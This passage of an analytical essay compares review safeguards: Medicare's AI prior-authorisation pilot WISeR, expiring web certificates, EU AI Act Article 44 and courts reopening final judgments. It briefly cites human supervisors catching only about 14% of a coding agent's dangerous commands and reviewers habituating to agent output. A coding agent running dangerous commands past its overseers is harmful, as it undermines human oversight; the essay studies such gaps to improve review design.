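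Without that, people have tried to infer AI's error rate from appeals. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a lawsuit against a large Medicare Advantage insurer, in which the plaintiffs alleged that more than 90% of an authorisation tool's denials were overturned on appeal, and took this as a sign that the tool was often wrong. But across all Medicare Advantage insurers, more than 80% of appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024, with or without AI. An overturn rate of 90% might mean that the tool was somewhat worse than usual, or only that different patients appealed.

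### WISeR: a clinician before every denial

Traditional Medicare seldom requires prior authorisation, but since January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has been testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. For skin substitutes, average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

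A private technology company reviews the requests in each state. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The doctor sends a request before treatment. A doctor who prefers not to can treat the patient first, and the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.
2. The company checks the request against Medicare's coverage rules, using AI or similar technology. If the request passes, the approval is valid for 120 days.
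3. If it seems to fail on medical grounds, one of the company's clinicians has to review it and confirm this before the company can deny it.
4. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with a company clinician who knows the specialty.
5. A formal appeal opens only if the doctor treats the patient anyway and files a claim. Medicare denies the claim without another medical review, and the doctor or patient can then appeal through the usual Medicare process.

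CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists automatically approving requests wherever possible as an aim. AI can therefore make the final decision to approve a request, but not to deny one. This reverses the arrangement in the coding agents, where software can deny an action by itself.

The last step is the weak point because a resubmission goes back to the company that issued the denial, and no one outside that company reviews the case until after treatment. Before going ahead with the treatment, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill will probably go without treatment, which leaves no claim to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, both the plan and the independent reviewer can reconsider a denial before the patient commits to treatment.

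### Paying the reviewer from the savings

The companies earn money from denials. For each one that qualifies, CMS pays

average Medicare cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount removes savings that Medicare's older checks would have produced anyway. The multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on a score that includes accuracy and speed. In a hypothetical case where a service costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 10%, a company with a top score earns $450 for a denial, and one with the worst possible score earns $405.

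CMS argues that the design discourages wrong denials. A company earns nothing for a denial that it reverses on resubmission within 120 days, and it must repay what it earned for a denial if a later appeal succeeds. It pays for reviewing every resubmission, while CMS pays it only once per patient and service within the 120 days. CMS also audits decisions for accuracy and includes the results in the quality score. CMS can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

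These safeguards seem strongest when a doctor contests the denial. If nobody does, the company keeps its payment unless an audit leads CMS to withhold it, and the audit's effect through the quality score is small. The worst score cuts the company's payment by 10%, so a company whose careless denials raised its number of paid denials by more than a ninth would still earn more in total than a careful one with a perfect score. Removal is a much more serious threat, but only if CMS is willing to use it. CMS's descriptions of the audits mention penalties for the company but no step for reopening the patient's request.

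CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that opposes the pilot. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a precedent in which CMS paid auditors a share of what they recovered, and the resulting denials created a large backlog of appeals.

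### The first results

Patients in the six states are getting less of the care that WISeR covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a *JAMA* study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%.

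The approval requirement probably caused most of the drop. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that procedures CMS had planned to include but never did showed no real decline. For injections, the gap shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, which suggests that early confusion caused part of it. For the other services, the gap shrank only from 21% to 18%.

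Neprash says the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Finding out would take a medical review of the patients who went without, including those whose doctors never sent a request. A fall in treatment counts as a saving in WISeR's accounts whether it came from a correct denial, a wrong one, or a doctor who gave up.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained internal records by suing CMS. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents the first thousand pages. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. EFF reports that many answers missed the 72-hour target and that one request waited 83 days. Traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation schemes denied 22.9% of requests in 2024, a lower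 rate than Virtix's, but they cover different services.

The records also show a likely source of wrong approvals. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Appeals could not show how many of those requests should have been denied.

A wrong rejection can delay treatment even when the doctor gets it reversed. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state, could not walk because of back pain, and his doctor prescribed a steroid injection. According to the newsletter, Virtix denied the request after three weeks, and approval took another four.

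### The dispute over transparency

CMS has published detailed rules for the pilot but much less about how it is working. In June 2026, Democrats in Congress asked for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). TELCOR, a software company, lists some of their questions, including how often doctors get to speak to a reviewing clinician after a denial and when CMS will publish its first audit.

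In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released another 800 pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, the records show that within three months CMS had questioned at least four of the six companies or asked them for plans to correct their performance. This is some evidence that CMS supervises the companies, though the problems it raised were delays, technical failures and poor communication, which are easier to spot than a wrong medical judgment.

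EFF's main objection is that a clinician's signature may not be much of a safeguard. The clinician needs enough time to read the request and the authority to reject the software's recommendation. CMS says that licensed clinicians decide every recommendation not to pay, and that they follow standardised, transparent and evidence-based procedures, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). CMS wrote this before the October release, so its statement doesn't address the new records. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, told KFF Health News that the pilot is meant to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

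Knowing how often the clinicians approve a request after the software has recommended denial would help settle the argument. If they almost never do, either the software is excellent or the clinicians are accepting its recommendations without scrutiny, and a blind second review of a sample could show which.

Congress has not intervened so far. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that CMS should have submitted the pilot to lawmakers before starting it, according to Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

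### Human review before the denial or after it

WISeR relies mainly on having a person check every denial before it is issued, while Medicare Advantage relies mainly on reviewing denials again when someone asks. The two safeguards can be combined. WISeR also keeps Medicare's appeals, and many private insurers have pledged that medical professionals will review all clinical denials.

Review in advance protects patients who would never appeal, and it prevents both the denial and the delay. Whether it corrects more errors than appeals do depends on how many denials are wrong. Appeals reversed about 9 of every 100 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. If 20 of every 100 denials were wrong (an invented figure) and every reversal corrected an error, appeals corrected 46% of the wrong denials. If 50 were wrong, appeals corrected only 19%. A clinician who reads every proposed denial would have to catch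 a larger share of the wrong ones to correct more errors than appeals do.

An attentive doctor with the full file should manage it easily. But the testers who supervised a coding agent caught only about 14% of the dangerous commands, and a clinician who caught errors at that rate would correct fewer than the appeals did in either example. I expect clinicians to do much better because they have professional duties and know the subject, but CMS would have to measure how many errors they catch.

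Review after a denial lets the doctor add evidence that was missing the first time, and it can bring the case to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the decision. WISeR allows new evidence on resubmission, but the clinician who considers it still works for a company that earns money if the denial stands.

Neither design does much about wrong approvals. A Medicare Advantage plan pays for its own, so it has a reason to look for them. In WISeR the government pays and the company earns nothing from an approval, so the company has a financial interest in approving too little. CMS's audits could catch wrong approvals if they include approved requests in their samples. The pilot exempts doctors from review if at least 90% of their requests passed, but the company can still ask each exempt doctor for up to ten sets of records a year. Medicare takes back the payment for any treatment that wasn't medically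 necessary.

To address wrong denials, WISeR could adopt the forwarding rule from Medicare Advantage. If a company refused a request a second time, it would have to send the file to an independent reviewer before treatment, and would lose its payment if the reviewer disagreed. This would cost money and add some delay, but only when a doctor had already asked twice. The company would also have a stronger reason to get the second decision right than the quality score provides, since that score can cut its pay by at most a tenth.

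## Approvals that expire: web security certificates and the EU AI Act

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, an approval lasts 120 days, and a doctor who has not used it by then has to ask again. This works as a small sunset clause, because a wrong approval ends unless somebody renews it, even if nobody suspects it is wrong. An approval can also be limited by number of uses, as in Codex, where a user's approval of a denied action covers a single retry.

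How much this helps depends on the renewal. If the renewal repeats the first mistake, the wrong approval carries on as before.

### How long a wrong approval lasts

Suppose that an approval lasts for a time T, that its holder always applies to renew it, and that each renewal catches the error with probability r, independently of the others. The error ends at the first renewal with probability r, at the second with probability (1 − r)r, at the third with probability (1 − r)²r, and so on. It therefore survives for 1/r terms on average, and its average life is

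T / r

With a one-year term and a 50% chance that each renewal catches a wrong approval (r = 0.5), a wrong approval lasts two years on average. With r = 0.05, it lasts twenty years on average, and about 60% of wrong approvals remain in force after ten renewals. A one-month term would cut the twenty years to twenty months but require twelve times as many renewals.

The value of r can be far below the reviewer's general accuracy, because it covers only errors that a reviewer has already missed once. The three models that repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors would have an r of about 0.04 for errors of that kind. An AI that rereads the same kettle listing a year later could well have an even lower r.

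The model's weakest assumption is that renewals are independent. Suppose the reviewer always spots half of the errors at renewal and never spots the other half. The average r is 0.5, but the model's figure of two years is badly wrong, because half of the errors last one year and the rest last until something other than a renewal ends them. So expiry does little when the same reviewer sees the same evidence, however short the term. Raising r requires a different reviewer or new evidence, such as a year of customer returns for the kettle. Similarly, rechecking stored proofs with a corrected Lean kernel can catch errors that the old kernel missed.

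An approval can also be right at first and become wrong later. If the change comes at a random moment, the next renewal is on average half a term away, and the error lasts T(1/r − 1/2) on average. If renewals always detect the change, the error lasts half a term on average. Much of the argument for short-lived web certificates is based on such changes.

### What a web certificate certifies

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site sends a certificate, a small signed file that links its domain name, such as example.com, to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to check such links, signs the file. By signing, the authority attests that whoever requested the certificate controlled the domain at the time of the check. A fraudster can get a certificate for a domain they own, so having one is not evidence that a site is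 honest.

Authorities issue most certificates without any human review:

1. Software on the website's server requests a certificate for the domain.
2. The authority replies with a random code.
3. The server publishes the code on the site or in the domain's public records.
4. The authority looks for the code and, if it finds it, signs the certificate.
5. The server repeats the process before the certificate runs out.

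Web security certificates are probably the largest working example of automated approval with expiry, since hundreds of millions of sites rely on them. When a certificate holder has lost control of the domain, r is close to 1, because they normally can't publish the code. But an attacker who has taken over the domain's records will pass every check until the owner gets them back.

### Why withdrawing a certificate early works poorly

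An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, and in some circumstances industry rules require it to do so within 24 hours. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets those rules. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains why revocation has been unreliable.

A revocation protects people only if their browsers receive it. In the traditional design, the browser queries a separate server to check whether the certificate is still valid. A page that loads content from many domains can set off dozens of these queries, which slow the page down and can reveal to the authority which sites a person visits. If no answer comes, the browser has to block a site that is probably fine or load it without the check. Browsers have generally loaded the site, so an attacker who controls the victim's connection can get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking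 the query. Authorities also often miss the deadline for revoking certificates, even when they know exactly which ones are affected.

Expiry avoids all of this because the browser only has to compare the certificate's expiry date with its own clock. Under the Forum's rules, the authority need not offer revocation for short-lived certificates, defined at first as those valid for up to 10 days and later as those valid for up to 7.

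### DigiNotar and the public logs

In July 2011 an intruder in the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of false certificates. One, dated July 10, covered Google's domains, and somebody used it to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked some of the certificates, but it missed this one and did not tell the public. The certificate came to light in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because DigiNotar was not on Chrome's built-in list of the authorities that Google used. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt in September.

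The false certificate was due to last two years. A 47-day limit would have made it expire on August 26, only three days before it was actually revoked. While the intruder controlled the system, r was zero anyway, because the intruder could have issued a replacement.

No outsider could see DigiNotar's approvals. To fix this, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a set of logs that anyone can read and nobody can rewrite without being detected. An authority submits each certificate to the logs and gets back signed receipts, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without them. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then a major authority, had issued without permission.

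The logs help catch mistakes only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued a dozen certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the network company Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's monitoring missed them until outsiders raised the matter in September 2025. Fina had kept issuing the certificates without correcting the mistake, as the model predicts when r is near zero.

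### From 398 days to 47

The Forum's first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, with a planned cut to 39. *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days* (Ristić, 2025) reports that Apple imposed the 398-day limit in 2020, after certificate authorities had refused to shorten lifetimes voluntarily. The authorities had little choice but to comply, since few customers would buy a certificate that fails on Apple's devices.

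Apple proposed the next cut to the Forum. Voting closed on April 11, 2025, with 25 authorities in favour, 5 abstaining and none opposed. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the dates. The last two columns of the table apply the T/r model with invented values of r.

| Certificate issued | Maximum life | Average life of an error if r = 0.5 | If r = 0.05 |
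| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 2.2 years | 21.8 years |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 1.1 years | 11.0 years |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 0.5 years | 5.5 years |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 0.3 years | 2.6 years |

The ballot's main reason for shortening certificate lives is that a certificate describes the facts at one moment and becomes less reliable with age. A domain may change hands, or a former hosting company may still hold the key. Shorter lives also limit the damage when an authority issues a certificate improperly, and partly make up for the weakness of revocation. They would also let the web replace a flawed cryptographic method quickly.

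A less prominent change in the ballot, which may matter as much, shortens the time an authority can reuse an earlier check that a site controls its domain. The limit falls in stages from 398 days to 10. If it had stayed at 398, a site could have renewed a 47-day certificate about eight times without anyone checking again that it still controlled the domain. Under the old rules, someone who passed the check and lost the domain the next day could get a new 398-day certificate 398 days after the check, and so hold a valid certificate until 796 days after it. From 2029 the longest possible gap between the check and the certificate's expiry is 57 days.

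Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, written for the certificate authority DigiCert, calls the proposal hotly contested, while Ristić saw little resistance from certificate authorities. Both may be right, because the proposal went through several versions before the unopposed vote. Many of the complaints came from system administrators, who objected to the extra work after Apple suggested the change in October 2024. Anyone who installs certificates by hand, perhaps because old equipment can't renew them automatically, will have to replace each one about eight times a year.

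The CA/Browser Forum points out that certificate authorities have always had to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so site owners should already be able to replace one in a day. It admits that many owners have never worked that way. It also accepts that nobody can foresee every effect of the change, so it spread the cuts over three years and left room to alter them.

### Article 44 of the EU AI Act

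Under the EU's AI Act, some AI systems classed as high-risk need a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a member state. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits these certificates to four years for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and five years for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The provider can ask for an extension, but the notified body has to reassess the system first.

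The notified body also has a power like revocation. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, and the provider doesn't fix the problem by a deadline the body sets, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate and give reasons. There must be a procedure for appealing its decisions, including those on certificates it has issued, but Article 44 doesn't specify who may appeal or who hears the case. If only providers can appeal, the procedure will correct wrongly refused certificates but not wrongly issued ones.

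Four years is a long time in AI. A four-year certificate issued when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have run until November 2026. With r = 0.5, an error would last eight years on average. The expiry date is therefore mostly a backstop. Another article of the Act requires a new assessment whenever a system is substantially modified, and a system under active development will usually reach that point before its certificate expires. Expiry matters more for a system that its provider leaves unchanged while attackers find new methods or customers use it on different people.

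The value of r under Article 44 is unknown. A full reassessment could bring in new evidence, but the provider chooses and pays the notified body, and Article 44 doesn't require the provider to use a different one at renewal.

The rule also applies to fewer systems than it seems to. Annex III includes AI for hiring, education and credit scoring, but according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Annex III categories for notified bodies currently concern only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. Providers of the other Annex III systems assess their own products, so they have no certificate to expire.

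### In force, but probably unused

Article 44 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*, and the July 2026 amendments left it unchanged. But the amendments postponed the requirements that a certified system has to meet, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I.

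There seem to be no reports of an Article 44 certificate so far, and the state of preparations makes one unlikely soon. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric AI, the first accreditation under the Act. But accreditation recognises competence, and a member state still has to designate the company as a notified body. As of June 17, only 9 of the 27 member states had named both authorities the Act requires, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, suggests that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. Meanwhile, the amendments let bodies already approved under certain product laws assess the AI in those products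 if the bodies meet certain conditions. These bodies have until January 28, 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

Many systems will never need a certificate. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. If the provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model without certification. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but a face-recognition product for private customers that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale indefinitely. This is close to the opposite of a sunset clause, because the product skips the initial review and its permission never expires.

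### Medical devices may lose their expiry date

The EU has more experience with expiring certificates for medical devices, which last at most five years, and the Commission now wants to abolish the general limit. The European Commission's staff paper *Cost-savings* (2025) objects that recertification is required regardless of the device's risk or the manufacturer's record, creates peaks in workload, and takes notified bodies away from new devices. Under the proposal, certificates would generally have no end date unless the notified body had good reason to set one, but periodic reviews would continue, according to the UK Government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the wider reform on December 3, 2026. The full Parliament should vote between December 14 and 17, before negotiations with the member states,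 according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

Expiry and periodic review can involve exactly the same work. They differ in what happens when the review doesn't take place on time. Let q be the chance that it does. Under expiry, a wrong approval continues only if the review takes place and misses the error, so its average life is

T / (1 − q(1 − r))

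Under periodic review, it ends only if the review takes place and catches the error, which gives

T / (qr)

With invented values of T = 5 years, q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, a wrong approval lasts 8.3 years under expiry and 12.5 years under periodic review. But expiry also removes a fifth of the sound devices at each renewal because the notified body was too busy to review them. If every review takes place on time, the two formulas give the same answer.

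The Commission's preference is defensible while notified bodies are short of capacity, because losing a sound device can hurt patients more than keeping a doubtful one. Fearing shortages, the EU has already given older devices more time to move to the current rules, until the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and 2028 for medium-risk ones. This suggests that sunset clauses are also limited by lawmakers' willingness to enforce them, since lawmakers are likely to postpone the date if too many important approvals are about to lapse at once.

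### Lapses and renewal by habit

A forgotten renewal can stop a working system. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on the British operator O2's network. Automatic renewal prevents most such lapses because the software can start weeks early and retry if an attempt fails.

Renewals also reject some sound approvals. If each renewal rejects a share f of them, a sound approval lasts T/f on average, where T is the time between renewals. The marketplace's second reviewer reversed 5% of correct decisions. At that rate, an honest seller would keep a listing for about 20 years on average with yearly renewals, but for less than two with monthly ones. Shorter terms therefore shorten the average life of sound and wrong approvals in the same proportion. Web certificates avoid this problem because a site that fails the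 check by accident can repeat it within minutes, whereas a manufacturer that fails a medical reassessment can't.

With human reviewers, r may also fall over time. *Habituation at the Gate* found that people approved more of the coding agents' work as they gained experience, and a system that has passed three times probably gets an easier fourth review. Suppose r is 0.5 at the first renewal and halves at each one after that. The share of wrong approvals that no renewal ever catches is then

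(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…

or about 29%, however short the term.

Some laws make renewal the default. The AI Act gives the Commission certain powers for five years at a time, including the power to change the list of high-risk uses. Each period renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object at least three months before it ends. Nine months before the end, the Commission has to report on how it has used the powers, which gives the Parliament and the governments a scheduled occasion to object.

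An organisation can guard against renewal out of habit by measuring r directly. It could mix files with known faults into the genuine renewals and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also hide the earlier verdicts from them. The standing permissions users give coding agents would be a natural place to try expiry. A rule that lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking could lapse after a month, and the renewal prompt could list what the agent had done under it. The user would then judge a record of actions instead of guessing in advance what the rule might allow.

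## Courts that reopened their own final judgments

A court's final judgment has no expiry date, and when a country's highest court makes a mistake, no higher court can correct it. In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final".

The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen* describes the case of four black prisoners, sentenced to death in North Carolina, who claimed that racism had tainted the selection of their juries. They asked federal courts to re-examine convictions that the state courts had let stand, and they lost. Justice Jackson agreed with the result but distrusted repeated review. He argued that any court reviewing another's decisions will reverse some of them because judges differ in outlook, and that a reversal does not prove the second court is right. He thought a court above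 the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose two courts each decide 80% of cases correctly and make their errors independently. The second court reverses the first in 32 of every 100 cases. Sixteen of those reversals correct an error and sixteen create one, so the final decisions are still 80% correct, despite the expense of a second hearing. Another hearing improves accuracy only if the later court has some advantage, such as better evidence or more time.

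Refusing to reconsider a case can also be harsh. In one of the North Carolina suits, the state's highest court had declined to consider the appeal because it arrived one day after the 60-day deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the missed deadline also barred the prisoners, who faced execution, from federal review.

Most legal systems let courts reopen a final judgment only on narrow grounds, and those grounds determine which errors can be corrected.

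### The Pinochet judgment

On November 25, 1998, five judges of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from arrest. Spain wanted to try him for torture and other crimes. The human rights group Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against immunity. One of the three judges in the majority, Lord Hoffmann, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled, and he had not told the parties about this role.

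Pinochet's lawyers learned of Lord Hoffmann's link to Amnesty largely by luck. An anonymous caller told them on December 7, 1998, and a letter from Amnesty's lawyers confirmed it the next day. On December 17 five other House of Lords judges set the ruling aside. *In re Pinochet* (1999) gives their reasons.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that the highest court must be able to correct an injustice caused by its own order, since nobody else can. But the court would use this power only for a party who had suffered an unfair procedure through no fault of their own, and never "just because it is thought that the first order is wrong".

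A judge who helps to run an organisation allied with one of the parties, and working for the same cause, is automatically disqualified unless he discloses the link. The judges applied this rule to Lord Hoffmann without finding that he was biased or asking what he had said in the panel's private discussions. The court had applied the same rule to financial interests in 1852, when it set aside a decision by a Lord Chancellor who had forgotten that he owned shares in the company before him.

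A court can check a ground like this without hearing the case again, because it only has to find out whether the judge chaired the charity and whether he told the parties. Ali's narrow rule for AI reviewers was similar in that it allowed a replacement only with a record that a program could check. But anyone who loses can say that the judges reasoned badly, so a court that accepted this as a ground would never finish a case.

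Nobody had criticised four of the original five judges, but they had already taken a position on the question, so the Lords also sent the appeal to a new panel. In March 1999 seven Law Lords decided the case again in *R v Evans and others, ex parte Pinochet Ugarte* (1999). Six ruled against Pinochet, but the rehearing changed the substance of the decision because they excluded the charges of torture from before September 29, 1988, which made up most of the case.

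The episode also illustrates Jackson's point about outlook. Fifteen judges ruled on immunity across the three hearings, including the one in the lower court, and six of them would have upheld it in full. If each judge had kept the same view, Pinochet would have had about a 29% chance of winning before a random panel of five of them.

### India's curative petition

India's Supreme Court has made reopening its own judgments a regular procedure. A party who loses there can file a review petition, which normally goes back to the same judges. If that fails, the party can file a *curative petition*, which five judges created in 2002 in *Rupa Ashok Hurra*.

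The judges named two situations in which a petitioner is entitled to relief. In one, the judgment harmed somebody who was not a party or never received notice of the case. In the other, a judge failed to disclose a link to the parties or the subject, as in Pinochet's case. The judges declined to give a complete list, but said the general purpose was to prevent abuse of the court's process and cure a gross miscarriage of justice.

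The procedure makes petitions hard to bring:

1. A senior advocate, a barrister whom the court has recognised for standing and ability, certifies that the petition meets the requirements.
2. The petition goes to the three most senior judges of the court, together with the judges who gave the original judgment if they are still available.
3. These judges read the papers in private. The court holds a hearing only if a majority of them think the case needs one.
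4. If they find the petition baseless and vexatious, they can order the petitioner to pay heavy costs.

The advocate's certificate means that a lawyer with a reputation to protect screens the petition before it takes up the time of five judges. Including the original judges is more doubtful. They know the case, but they have already rejected the petitioner's arguments at least once and usually twice. The three senior judges are meant to provide the fresh view that the Lords wanted from an entirely new panel.

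Review and curative petitions almost never succeed. The table combines two answers the Ministry of Law and Justice gave to Parliament, *Review Petitions* (2021) and *Curative Petitions* (2021).

| Petition | Dismissed, 2011 to 2020 | Allowed, 2010 to July 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review, civil | 19,710 | 92 |
| Review, criminal | 6,087 | 48 |
| Curative, civil | 2,155 | 0 |
| Curative, criminal | 620 | 3 |

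The court allowed roughly 1 in 185 review petitions and, over a slightly different period, 1 in 900 curative petitions. Thousands of losing parties have nothing to lose by trying again, so most of the petitions may have been hopeless. The rates therefore can't show whether the judges were too strict.

The dismissals themselves don't help either, because they contain so little detail. The order in the Supreme Court of India's *Puspha L. Tolani v. Directorate of Revenue Intelligence & Ors* (2025) is typical. The judges state that they have read the papers and that the petition falls outside the 2002 grounds, but they give no reason specific to the case. Nobody outside the court could tell from such an order whether the judges had missed something.

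### The Delhi Metro ruling

In April 2024 the court used a curative petition to reverse itself on the substance of a commercial dispute. A private company had contracted to run the metro line to Delhi's airport. In July 2012 it told the state-owned Delhi Metro that the structure had dangerous defects. The contract gave Delhi Metro 90 days to fix them or take "effective steps" towards doing so. The company ended the contract in October because defects remained, but the following January the safety commissioner cleared the line to run with speed limits.

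In 2017, arbitrators awarded the company half a billion dollars (Desai, Kabra and colleagues, 2024, *Indian Supreme Court sets aside half a billion dollar arbitral award*). A single judge of the Delhi High Court upheld the award, but two other judges of that court struck most of it down. Two judges of the Supreme Court restored it in 2021 and then refused to review their decision.

In *Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Ltd. v. Delhi Airport Metro Express Pvt. Ltd* (2024), three judges of the Supreme Court of India decided that their colleagues had been wrong to restore an arbitration award. The arbitrators had treated the safety certificate as irrelevant and had never explained why Delhi Metro's repairs did not count as effective steps. The judges held that no reasonable tribunal could have reached that result, and that the earlier decision had therefore caused a grave miscarriage of justice.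 They ordered Delhi Airport Metro Express to return the money it had received.

The company's lawyers had objected that this was a second review under another name. Every party had been heard, and no judge had concealed a connection to the case. LiveLaw's *The Last Chance After Last Chance* describes curative petitions as limited to two major grounds, and Prasanna's *The Supreme Court's Uncertain Jurisdiction in the s.377 Curative Petition* had argued for a similarly narrow reading in an earlier dispute. The Supreme Court Observer's *Curative Petitions* recounts that in 2023 five judges had refused to reopen the compensation for victims of the Bhopal gas disaster, rejecting the idea of an "expansive" curative power.

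However, the 2002 judges had deliberately not limited reopening to the two situations they named, and the court had already gone beyond them. In 2014 it commuted a death sentence because the prisoner was mentally ill and had waited eight years for an answer to a plea for mercy.

The ruling probably stays within the wording of the 2002 judgment, but it abandons the principle that made the Pinochet ground workable. "Grave miscarriage of justice" covers any mistake on the merits that later judges consider serious enough, so the only limit is their self-restraint. The judges seem to have recognized this danger, because they warned against routinely allowing a fourth or fifth round of litigation over arbitration awards.

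It is also hard to be sure that the final decision was the best one. Of the eleven arbitrators and judges who ruled on the award, six would have let it stand. The last three judges argued specifically that the tribunal had left a term of the contract unexplained, which is better evidence of a mistake than a mere difference of opinion. The reversal came almost twelve years after the dispute began and did not fully end it, since contempt proceedings between the same parties were still before the Supreme Court of India in January 2026.

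### Thirteen convictions on one confession

Surendra Koli's curative petition, from 2025, had a firmer basis. Koli, a domestic worker in Noida, near Delhi, faced thirteen murder trials after police found human remains near his employer's house. All thirteen relied on the same confession and the same recoveries of remains, and all ended in conviction. The Supreme Court upheld one of the convictions in 2011 and refused to review it in 2014.

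In 2023 the High Court acquitted Koli in the other twelve cases. He had confessed after about sixty days in police custody without meaningful legal help, and people had already been digging at the site before he supposedly led the police there. India's Supreme Court affirmed the acquittals in July 2025. His one remaining conviction, which the Supreme Court had also affirmed, rested on the same evidence it had now rejected in the twelve other cases. In *Surendra Koli v. State of Uttar Pradesh and Another* (2025), the court held that the two results could not both stand and set aside the last conviction.

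Inconsistency between verdicts is a useful ground for reopening a case because it falls between a procedural error and a full review of the merits. A court can establish that two cases rest on the same evidence without first deciding which outcome was right. Software could search an AI reviewer's past verdicts for such inconsistencies far more easily than lawyers can search case law. But comparing verdicts doesn't reveal an error when all of them are wrong in the same way. Koli's thirteen convictions were consistent with one another for years, and the conflict appeared only after a court examined the confession properly.

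### An outside commission

England, Wales and Northern Ireland give the job of finding wrongful convictions to a separate public body, the Criminal Cases Review Commission. Parliament created it in 1995, after courts had quashed several notorious convictions for terrorist bombings, and it began work in 1997. It cannot quash a conviction itself. It works as follows:

1. A convicted person applies, free of charge and usually after an ordinary appeal has failed.
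2. The commission investigates. It can demand files from public bodies, order scientific tests and have police officers make inquiries.
3. It may refer the case if it sees a "real possibility" that the appeal court would not uphold the conviction. Except in unusual circumstances, this has to come from evidence or an argument that the courts have not already considered.
4. The appeal court must hear a referred case, and it quashes the conviction if it finds it unsafe.

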